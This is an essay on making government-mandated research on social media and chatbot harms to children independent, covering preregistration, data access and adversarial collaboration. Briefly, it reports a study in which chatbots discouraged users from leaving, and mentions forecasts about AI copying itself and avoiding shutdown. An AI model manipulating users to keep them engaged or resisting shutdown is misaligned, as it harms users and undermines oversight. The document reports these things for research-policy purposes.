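The public documents do allow outsiders to find problems. In its methodology report, eSafety describes the baseline survey as complete before the law took effect on 10 December. According to the minutes of the 11 December meeting, however, the survey was to stay open until 15 December so that the team could reach its target, and platforms had begun removing accounts on 4 December. At the time of the meeting, 3,751 parent-child pairs had completed the survey, whereas the protocol gives a final figure of 4,121. Unless the earlier count was out of date, about 370 pairs, or 9% of the total, completed the survey after the law took effect.

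The team had noticed the problem and added a question to identify children who had lost their accounts. Any error is probably small, and would tend to make the law look less effective, because some of these children would be counted as never having had an account. Most large studies have flaws of this kind. But readers can know about this one only because eSafety publishes its minutes, and the evaluation reports should describe it properly.

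#### The advisers and their powers

Stanford's Social Media Lab, led by Jeff Hancock, is the main academic partner. eSafety's web page *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists 11 other advisers from psychology, public health and education. One is Amy Orben, whom JCOTS quoted on how companies use scientific uncertainty to delay accountability. The academics helped design the study. They also review its public reports and can lead their own papers. Under their agreements, eSafety can check manuscripts for factual errors and confidential information but cannot stop publication, a valuable protection that many academics working for governments don't have.

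Their formal power over the plan is weaker. Under the group's terms of reference, eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Academic Advisory Group* (2025), an eSafety manager chairs the meetings, and eSafety makes the final decisions in consultation with Stanford when time is short. Members are unpaid, so they have no fee to lose by raising objections, but they also have less time to give. They must avoid public comments that could compromise the evaluation's objectivity "(real or perceived)", and must consult eSafety before seeking other funding for related work. The rule on comments is meant to keep campaigners off the panel, but it could also discourage members from saying publicly that the design is poor.

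A reviewer of a registered report can refuse to approve a plan, which stops the study from going ahead in that form. The Australian advisers can object, resign or publish a critical paper later. eSafety would probably find it embarrassing to ignore advisers this eminent, but an agency that chose weaker advisers could copy the arrangement and get very little scrutiny.

#### The first findings

eSafety published the first results in *Early days, early insights* (July 2026), based on about 1,000 parents and children from the original sample. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first few months. The regulator also published findings it can't have wanted. The share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing.

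The summary alone mentions about a dozen statistically significant changes, and eSafety says it focused on significant findings throughout the report. Some of the changes are large, but others are tiny, such as a rise in use of the streaming site Kick from 0.2% of children to 1.1%. How seriously to take the tiny ones depends on how many comparisons the team made and whether it used a stricter threshold for significance to account for them. The fall in accounts doesn't have this problem, since it is large and concerns the one thing the law directly requires.

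The choice of headline result also matters. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, looked mainly at how much teenagers used social media and found little evidence that use had fallen. This doesn't necessarily conflict with eSafety's study, because children can watch videos without an account or use someone else's. In eSafety's data, girls were using social media as often as before, while boys were using it somewhat less. A government that wanted the law to look successful would lead with accounts, and a platform that wanted it repealed would lead with use. A plan that ranked the outcomes in advance would prevent either from choosing the headline after seeing the results.

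Preregistration can't solve the evaluation's biggest problem, which is that the law applies to every child in the country. With no unaffected group, the law's effects are hard to separate from changes that come with age. The team will compare children who comply with those who don't, but the two groups' parents probably differ in strictness and in many other ways. The Stanford lab has also planned surveys in Britain, New Zealand and California, which could provide a better comparison.

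Other researchers are studying the same law under their own plans. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a published protocol for four rounds of data collection. Aliza Werner-Seidler belongs to both this team and the official one, but eSafety doesn't control this team's analysis. If several teams commit to different plans and then reach similar answers, readers have much less reason to worry that any one sponsor influenced the findings.

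### Who would review a government's plan

A registered report depends on a journal promising to publish the results, but a mandated study usually produces a government report. Sending the plan to a journal as well is possible but slow. The Australian protocol was under review in February 2026 and in print by late August, after the first findings. *BMJ Open* published it only as a protocol, which doesn't commit the journal to publishing the results.

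An agency could instead build the same steps into its contract. It would pay four or five outside experts to review the plan, ideally including some who expect to find harm and some who don't. Someone other than the agency should pick them, because the agency could choose reviewers who would approve a slanted design. Officials could submit written comments at the same stage. Once the reviewers approved the plan, the agency would sign a commitment to accept and publish the report as long as the researchers followed it. This would serve the same purpose as a journal's in-principle acceptance. An official who later complained that the sample was too small would have to explain why he had accepted it before seeing the results.

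Peer Community In Registered Reports, run by researchers, reviews study plans outside journals. A team submits a short outline first, and the service books reviewers while the team writes the full plan. A government panel could do the same, and with paid reviewers and fixed dates it could probably finish its review in six to eight weeks.

### Working to a statutory deadline

An eight-week review takes up a much larger share of a one-year study than of a four-year one. Legislators can set one deadline for the approved plan and a later one for the report, so that a late start doesn't leave too little time for the review. A deadline that leaves no time to review a plan is probably too tight for new research on children's mental health. The agency would then do better to review existing studies and say that it has done so.

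Deadlines also tempt researchers to report selectively in long studies, because politicians need answers before the work is complete. In Australia, the last survey is due in November and December 2027, and eSafety expects to publish its final report in early 2028. The independent review must take place within two years of December 2025, so it will probably have to start from interim results. If the team chose which outcomes to report after seeing the results at each stage, it could present whichever looked best at the time. The plan should therefore list the outcomes that every interim report will include, however they turn out.

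Studies of chatbots will often use existing conversations, so the researchers need to show that they registered the plan before looking at the data. The best proof is a dated record of someone else handing them the data. In Australia, a contractor collects the survey answers, removes the names and passes the files to eSafety, so a record of each transfer could show when eSafety received them. An agency could ask whoever holds a set of chat logs to release them only after the plan is public. The researchers could also develop their analysis on a small part of the data, register it, and then run it once on the rest.

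### When the product changes halfway through

A drug stays the same during a trial, but a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, or add parental controls because a study is under way. Researchers who keep strictly to their original plan could end up measuring the effects of a product that no longer exists, but if they are free to change the plan, they could do so whenever early results disappoint their sponsor.

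The Australian team faces the same difficulty, because what it is studying depends on how strictly platforms apply the law. On 31 March 2026, in the middle of the first follow-up survey, eSafety announced that it was moving towards enforcement. Families who answered in April may therefore have faced somewhat different conditions from those who answered in March. By design, the researchers also revise their questions as they learn more. This is sensible for a new law, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change was reasonable or merely convenient.

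Researchers can prepare for much of this in the plan. They can define the product by its features, such as memory of past conversations or messages that urge a user to stay, instead of by brand name. They can record the date and, where possible, the model version for every conversation, and say in advance which changes will lead them to analyze the data before and after separately. If a change they didn't plan for occurs, they can post a dated amendment explaining why it is needed. People who haven't seen the results should decide whether to amend the plan, and the final report should give the original analysis next to the revised one.

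Some measures have to stay the same so that later results can be compared with earlier ones. A study could drop a question about an app that has closed, or add one about a new voice mode, without much harm. But if it replaced its measure of depression halfway through, nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from a change in the children or from the new questions. The plan should list these core measures from the start, and the researchers should need the reviewers' agreement to change them.

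## Getting data that the sponsor does not control

A good plan is of little use if researchers cannot get the data it calls for. Most of the data a chatbot study needs belong to the companies: the conversations, records of who used the product and for how long, and the results of experiments that gave different users different versions of it.

### What surveys leave out

Surveys can measure things that companies don't record, such as whether a teenager sleeps badly or has friends. They are much worse at measuring what happens inside the product. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the US Congress's auditors. That figure doesn't show what the chatbots told them, and few people could repeat a conversation accurately months later. People are also bad at estimating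 how long they spend on an app. If the loneliest teenagers underestimate the most, a survey could miss a link between loneliness and heavy use that the company's records would show.

The most valuable records are probably from the companies' own design experiments. Technology companies routinely give a new feature to randomly chosen users and compare them with everyone else. If a company had tested a chatbot that remembers past conversations against one that doesn't, the results could show whether memory keeps people talking longer. Random assignment would prevent lonely people from skewing the results by choosing the chatbot with memory.

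Outsiders can run small experiments of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) describes one from 2025, in which several chatbots discouraged users from leaving when they said goodbye, and users who faced these tactics stayed longer. Outsiders can also test the finished product. *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (Klein, October 2026) says researchers found that ChatGPT was slow to tell parents about unsafe interactions. But a test like this can't show how many real families missed a warning.

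Some of the published evidence covers only a short period or comes from companies with a stake in the results. One study cited in a Congressional Research Service report found that companion chatbots reduced loneliness, but it lasted a week, and the relief was greatest on the first day. New York State's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among older people who tried a companion robot, in a pilot it ran with the manufacturer. The number of people who use Character.AI, a popular companion chatbot, also comes from the company. The report suggests that Congress fund studies lasting more than a year. These would address the short follow-up, but without usage records they would still depend on what people remember.

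### Who can say no

The forms of access differ mainly in who can refuse a researcher.

| Form of access | Who can refuse | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The company analyses its own data | The company, at every stage | Little beyond whether the published figures are consistent |
| The company invites academics | The company, at the start and wherever its terms allow | The plan, the code and the reasoning, but often not the raw data |
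| Researchers work in a secure environment | Whoever runs it, sometimes the company | The analysis, if a second team can get in and rerun it |
| The company hands everything to a third party | The company, once | Nearly everything the company recorded |
| A law gives vetted researchers access | A regulator | The records named in the request |
| An agency issues a compulsory order | A court, if the company challenges the order | Whatever the agency publishes |
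| Users donate their own data | Each user | Whole conversations, but only from volunteers |

In a secure environment, researchers log in to a protected computer system, analyse the records there and take away only results that someone has checked for private information. National statistics offices have long let researchers use tax and health records this way. This protects privacy well, but it protects independence only if someone other than the company decides who gets access and which results they can take out.

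Data donation bypasses the company almost completely, because users download their own histories and give them to researchers. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics (2024), many scholars turned to donation or web scraping after social media companies closed or restricted their data tools. A company can make the download awkward, but it can't choose the findings. The weakness is that people who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. A teenager who is ashamed of a conversation probably won't donate it, while someone suing the company might be glad to.

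### Meta's study of the 2020 election

The best-documented case of invited access is a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. Facebook, now Meta, set out the terms in advance (Facebook, 2020). Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose its 15 other members. The company paid for the research but not for the academics' time. It could check papers for confidential or personal information but could not reject them. Both sides would register their analysis plans before the studies began.

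In one of the experiments, reported in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), Meta invited 10.6 million randomly selected Facebook users, of whom 19,857 ended up in the main sample. The researchers offered 27% of them $150 to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. Because Meta switched off the accounts and supplied records of use, the researchers could see who had logged back in without having to ask. Staying away reduced people's political activity, mostly online, but had almost no effect on how polarised they were.

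The academics who led the paper had the final say over the analysis plan and the text. They registered the plan the day before Meta began switching off accounts, and updated it the day before the main follow-up survey. These are strong protections against a company changing the conclusions. But fewer than one in 500 invited people joined the main sample, and nobody can tell from the usage records how the others would have reacted.

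#### "Independence by permission"

Meta also let an outsider, University of Wisconsin–Madison professor Michael Wagner, observe more than 500 hours of meetings and read the team's emails and drafts. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner explains why he thought the research was rigorous and trustworthy but called the partnership "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

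He explained the phrase by pointing first to Meta's power to refuse the academics at several points. Meta could turn down requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. They could therefore test whether an existing feed was better or worse than one in date order, but not whether some other design would make people less hostile to their opponents. A chatbot study with the same limits could compare the versions a company already offers but not try out a new, safer one.

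The academics also did not have the raw data on individual users, which Wagner considers necessary for truly independent research. They could have had access by becoming temporary Meta employees, but refused because they wanted no financial tie to the company. Instead, they checked the code and watched on a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes in a planned analysis, but it is poorly suited to finding things nobody has thought to look for.

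The academics also depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one case, academics asked for data on who followed whom and Meta said no. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that they could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding.

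Finally, Meta influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. The academics agreed, with good reason, since experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to interest a leading journal. But as a result, the first headlines mostly cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that Meta's platforms alone did little to cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went further than the papers did. Facebook had hoped for the first papers in mid-2021, but they appeared in July 2023, which would have been too late for a legislature with a two-year deadline. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) were still releasing results in May 2025.

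Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the academics as having had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Wagner concludes in a published commentary, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, that independence by permission "is not independent at all". That seems too harsh, because Meta gave up control over the conclusions, which many government departments haven't done. But Meta still controlled whether the study happened and much of what the academics could ask. An AI company facing wrongful-death lawsuits would have good reason to refuse permission altogether.

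### Emergency changes to the feed

A later dispute exposed a problem that neither the academics' control nor the registered plans had prevented. In one of the first papers, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm sorts, with a feed in date order. The main result, according to the *Science* editorial *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), was that people with the date-ordered feed spent less time on the site, but their political attitudes hardly changed. The paper also found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed, which made the algorithm appear to protect against misinformation.

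The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partly to push down false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the changes were probably active.

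By a rough calculation, the emergency changes could have nearly doubled the algorithmic feed's measured advantage. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 items in the date-ordered feed came from untrustworthy sources. The algorithmic feed would then have had about 59, or 41% fewer. If the emergency changes had already cut that number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), or 22% fewer. The true effect on the result was probably smaller, because the changes began well into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation would have affected their estimate too.

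The original authors replied that they had compared the date-ordered feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They stood by their overall conclusions and said they had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* also reports Meta's response that it had been open about the measures. Wagner recalled that the changes were public knowledge but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. The editor of *Science* decided that the paper needed no correction, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

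The authors' reply is fair but incomplete. Nothing suggests that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to make changes during a disputed election. But the researchers had committed to a plan, and Meta could still change the product they were measuring. An AI company that knew the dates of a study could make its chatbot more cautious until the study ended. A data agreement should therefore require a dated log of every significant change, including changes to the hidden instructions that guide the chatbot's replies.

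The critics could check the result only because Meta had released another data set for a different purpose. By 2024 Meta had not updated that data set for two years, so nobody could use it to check a similar claim about a more recent election.

### Medtronic's bone-graft trials

Full access to data can change what people believe about a product's harms. The medical device company Medtronic sells rhBMP-2, a bone-growth protein that surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. *Under-reported complications related to BMP use in spine surgery* (Aspenberg, 2011) describes a review of 13 company-sponsored trials with 780 patients. The trials reported no complications due to the product, although regulators' records and independent case series contained several.

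In August 2011, after this became a public controversy, Medtronic agreed to give all its trial data to Yale University's Open Data Access Project. According to Orthopedics This Week, it also provided $2.5 million for two independent reviews. Yale chose the teams, one at the University of York in Britain and the other at Oregon Health & Science University. Both received records of 2,091 individual patients from 17 trials. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017) explain in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials* that the teams had no contact with each other or with Medtronic, and sent any questions through a coordinator at Yale. A Medtronic representative and other reviewers could comment on the draft reports.

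The York team compared the patient records with the journal articles. Rodgers, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data*, found that articles about the published randomised trials reported only about 23% of the adverse events those trials recorded (533 of 2,302). The figure was 11% for the version of the product that regulators had licensed. A University of York press notice, *Adverse events under-reported* (2013), gives slightly lower figures of 18.5% and 10.5%. The results on the product's benefits were almost the same in the journals as in the full data, so checking only those results would have revealed little wrong with the articles.

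#### How far the two teams agreed

The teams had the same data, aims and funding, but their reports differed. The ratios below compare patients who received the protein with patients who didn't.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones fused by 24 months | 1.14 (1.03 to 1.25), all operations together | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24) for operations from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41) from behind |
| Cancer by 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
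| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |
| Conclusion | More fusion, but too little pain relief to matter; cancer evidence inconclusive | No proven advantage over a bone graft; possibly important harms |

The disagreement about fusion is smaller than it looks. Oregon's estimate for operations from behind was higher than York's overall figure, but Oregon had split the patients into smaller groups, so neither of its results was statistically significant. On cancer, the teams nearly agreed about the risk at 48 months, but only Oregon published the alarming figure at 24 months. There were few cancers, of several kinds, and Oregon advised caution. Still, a company would naturally quote the 48-month figure, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the 24-month one.

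Because two teams did the work, readers could see which findings held up under a different method. With only one team, readers would have assumed its choices were the only reasonable ones. The teams registered short versions of their plans in February 2012, more than two months after the data arrived, so the registrations can't rule out that early looks at the data influenced the analysis. Having a second team also gives some protection against that.

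Medtronic could have refused to share its data, as most companies in its position presumably would. But once Yale had the data, Medtronic could no longer stop an inconvenient analysis, and Yale later opened the data to other researchers. A legislature could ask for the same arrangement with chatbot records. This would still miss harms that nobody had recorded, and a company that never asks users how they are has much less data to share than one that ran clinical trials.

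### Europe's right of access

Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a national regulator, rather than the company, decides whether researchers can have access to the company's unpublished data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can keep them secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator agrees, the company has to provide the data. The company can ask for changes only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously threaten security or confidential information. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision. This route opened in October 2025.

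The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to minors and to mental well-being. An American agency would therefore struggle to use Article 40 to study American teenagers. Researchers can ask for the results of experiments that a company has already run, but they can't make it run new ones, so Article 40 could not have produced the Meta deactivation study.

Chatbots fit the Act awkwardly. Article 40 applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, whereas most people talk to a chatbot in private. There are two ways in:

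- A chatbot may be part of a service that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into how X had built the chatbot Grok into its platform.
- A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. Even then, OpenAI could argue that the duty covers searches and not a late-night conversation about suicide.

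Most specialised companion chatbots will have too few users to be covered by the EU's data-access rules. Character.AI had just over 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, by its own count, so it could not have reached the EU threshold. A small service that attracts vulnerable teenagers may be more dangerous than a large one, but the law gives researchers no right to its data.

A legal right to data also needs enforcement, which can be slow. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. A company can lose such a case and still keep its data out of a study with a one-year deadline. The United States has no equivalent right, although Bagchi and colleagues mention a proposed law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, that could provide one.

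### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

American agencies can compel companies to answer questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to file special reports for a study even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025, its commissioners voted 3–0 to send such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI (FTC, 2025).

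The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gives each company 45 days to reply and requires an official to swear to the answers. It asks for much of what a harm study would need:

- the number of users in each age group, month by month;
- how long they spend on the product, including the heaviest 5% of users;
- every assessment of negative effects, before and after launch;
- the safeguards the company considered, and why it rejected any of them;
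- how it makes money from keeping people engaged.

The question about the heaviest users is especially useful because an average can hide a small group who talk to a chatbot for most of the day. The answer to the question about rejected safeguards might show that a company knew how to reduce a harm and decided not to. Academics working by invitation would be unlikely to get that answer.

However, the answers go to the FTC, not researchers. The FTC will report confidential business information only in combined or anonymous form, so outsiders may learn that "some companies" tested for dependence without learning which ones. The announcement also set no date for a report. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, but its staff did not publish their findings until September 2024, by which time most of the products had changed.

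The FTC also has its own interests. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, described both protecting children and fostering innovation as priorities when he announced the study. In autumn 2026 the FTC began a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). This may complicate the study, because companies that fear a penalty will have their lawyers write the answers to any related questions and will probably volunteer nothing.

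The FTC's power would be more useful to a mandated study if the law ordering the study also required the FTC to share the information it collects with the researchers, who would be bound by the same duty of confidentiality. The researchers could then compare a company's sworn figures with donated conversations and their own surveys.

### Privacy, consent and trade secrets

Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, often in enough detail to identify them without a name. The Congressional Research Service notes that more than 300,000 conversations with Grok leaked in 2025, some containing names and passwords. A research archive of children's conversations would need much better protection than those conversations had.

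Asking people for consent to link their conversations to a survey or health record changes who is in the study. A 14-year-old may talk to a chatbot because he can't talk to his parents, and he will drop out if they have to sign a form that tells them about it. Meta's election study handled this sensibly by asking for consent to analyse individuals' data and using combined figures for trends among all users. A chatbot study could likewise use combined figures to measure how common something is, and data from volunteers to find out how it affects people.

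Software can produce such totals without anyone reading the conversations. The Congressional Research Service cites a system at Anthropic that groups conversations into general patterns. This is good for privacy, but outsiders can't see whether the software misses veiled references to self-harm. They could check by running it on donated conversations that trained readers had already labelled. If it found only 60 of 100 known cases, a company-wide count of 6,000 genuine cases would suggest a true number of about 10,000. This correction would be rough, because donors may write differently from other users, but it would be better than accepting the company's count.

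Companies can also use privacy as an excuse to withhold data. Wagner said Meta was more reluctant to let researchers read posts closely than to share totals, for reasons of public relations as well as privacy. The company should therefore not decide whether a request is too intrusive. An ethics board or data protection authority could decide instead, and would have no reason to care whether the findings embarrassed the company.

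Trade secrets are a weaker objection, because few of the records a harm study needs reveal how a model works, and a secure environment can protect commercially sensitive ones, such as plans for new features. A company's internal research on harm is more difficult to handle. If regulators can demand every test a company runs, its lawyers may advise it to run fewer, since a company that knows less about its products has less to disclose. To counter this, a law could require large chatbot companies to collect a few basic measures, such as use by age group and the number of conversations that mention suicide, whether or not anyone is studying them. Wagner also wants legal protection for company researchers who tell outsiders what data exist, so that outsiders no longer have to ask exactly the right question.

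## Adversarial collaboration: having opponents design the study together

Researchers who have all the data they want still have to decide whom to compare with whom, for how long and on what measure. Preregistration puts those decisions on record but leaves them to the team, and therefore partly to whoever chose the team. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who expect different results have to agree on them before the study starts. Most projects follow roughly these steps:

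1. Someone recruits researchers from each side of a dispute.
2. The two sides look for a claim that they disagree about and that data could settle.
3. They agree on a test and write down what each possible result would mean, including the results that would count against them.
4. They appoint a neutral arbiter to settle arguments and hold the data.
5. The arbiter or another neutral team runs the study.
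6. Everyone publishes a joint report, with separate comments from each side where they still disagree.

### The Linda experiments

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) used the method on a dispute about a well-known puzzle in psychology. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. One group estimates how many of 100 people like her are bank tellers, and another estimates how many are both bank tellers and feminists. The second group's average estimate is often higher, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

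Daniel Kahneman thought people were judging how well Linda fitted a stereotype. Ralph Hertwig thought some of them took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, which would make a higher number than for bank tellers alone correct. He proposed the clumsier phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which rules out that reading. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. After the first experiment, each man could propose one more.

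| Average estimate per 100 people | "Bank tellers" | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: one unrelated job to estimate as well | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2 (Hertwig's): nothing else to estimate | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Experiment 3 (Kahneman's): five other descriptions to rank and estimate | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

In the Linda problem, Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Nobody had expected the extra items to matter so much. Hertwig concluded that a researcher could apparently make the error appear or disappear by choosing which extra items to include. Either man, working alone, could have run an honest, preregistered experiment that supported his own view.

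Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that people can overcome the stereotype in some conditions. They still disagreed about why. Chandrashekar and colleagues later repeated the work and found no support for the ambiguity explanation, according to the entry on *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

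Mellers and colleagues also published a protocol under which the arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. This rule would be useful in a study with a powerful sponsor. Mellers and colleagues believed the method was new, but acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Edwin Locke had already worked with two opponents in a similar way.

### Two theories of consciousness

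*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger project by the Cogitate Consortium. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

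Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then showed faces, objects and letters to 256 people for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and measured their brain activity in three ways. The teams developed their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
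| Integrated information | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the image | Passed, but information about which way a face pointed faded early |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back stay synchronised throughout | Failed: any synchrony was brief |
| Global workspace | The front responds when the image appears and again when it vanishes | It responded to the appearance but not, as predicted, to the disappearance |
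| Global workspace | The front carries what the person sees | It carried the type of image, but not which face or object it was |
| Global workspace | The front links briefly with visual areas | The planned measure did not support this, but an unplanned one did |

Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and gave each side space to respond. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results backed their overall claim. They thought the missing synchrony might reflect the equipment, since only 12 electrodes were in the relevant visual areas, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*, the other side's response, stressed the theory's successful predictions, such as the response when an image appears.

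Neither side abandoned its theory, but readers could compare these explanations with what each side had agreed to beforehand. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times (2025) that the most we can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". That would be enough for a mandated study, because it is meant to inform legislators, who can act even if the researchers still disagree.

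The project also shows how hard it is to keep opponents away from the data. Ferrante and colleagues say they separated the theories' supporters from data collection and analysis. But ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* lists Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, as leading a site that collected electrode data. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but an agency with a stake in the answer should expect critics to look for such overlaps.

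Opponents can also agree on a poor test. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the project revealed more about the weakness of the measurements than about the theories. Two teams studying chatbots could likewise agree on a questionnaire that turns out to measure loneliness badly.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

The best-known adversarial collaboration on AI took place in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. The other two sceptics and all of the worried participants were experts on the subject. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued and looked for questions whose answers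 would change their minds. Sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project, and worried participants 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
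| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping events | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' and the worried group's forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 barely converged, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had moved them. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's case well. They largely agreed about what AI would eventually be able to do and came fairly close on the very long-run danger, but their forecasts of when AI would take over from humans were four centuries apart. One of the best short-term questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics also assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group gave more weight to theoretical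 arguments with several steps.

These are opinions from 2023, and AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. The sceptics' belief in slow change now looks weaker. However, across all the subjects in the tournament, people who did better on short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-run risks, so a good record over three years is little evidence of who is right about 2100.

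The participants in that tournament had also argued for months, but neither side materially changed the other's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). One reason is probably that neither project could test the main disagreement. The participants could only exchange arguments about the distant future, whereas researchers who disagree about chatbots could run a trial and get results within a year or two.

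*Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests that other disputes about AI could be tested too. It analyses arguments about catastrophe, jobs and human relationships from a popular podcast, and finds that the speakers disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not morals. A study could test a causal claim, such as whether chatbots displace friendships, but it could not settle how much evidence a legislature needs before restricting a product, because that depends partly on values.

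### What an opponent adds

An opponent would refuse to sign a plan that followed teenagers for only two weeks, or one that recruited only from a support group for people hurt by chatbots. Reviewers of a registered report might also object, but they have less reason to look for every trick than someone whose own theory is at risk.

Some evidence suggests that study designs favor the researchers' own views. Mudrik and colleagues (2025) cite research on consciousness in which an experiment's methods predicted which theory it would support, regardless of its findings. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report a similar observation from arbiters who had watched opposing teams argue over designs. The arbiters could see that each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident and contradictory results.

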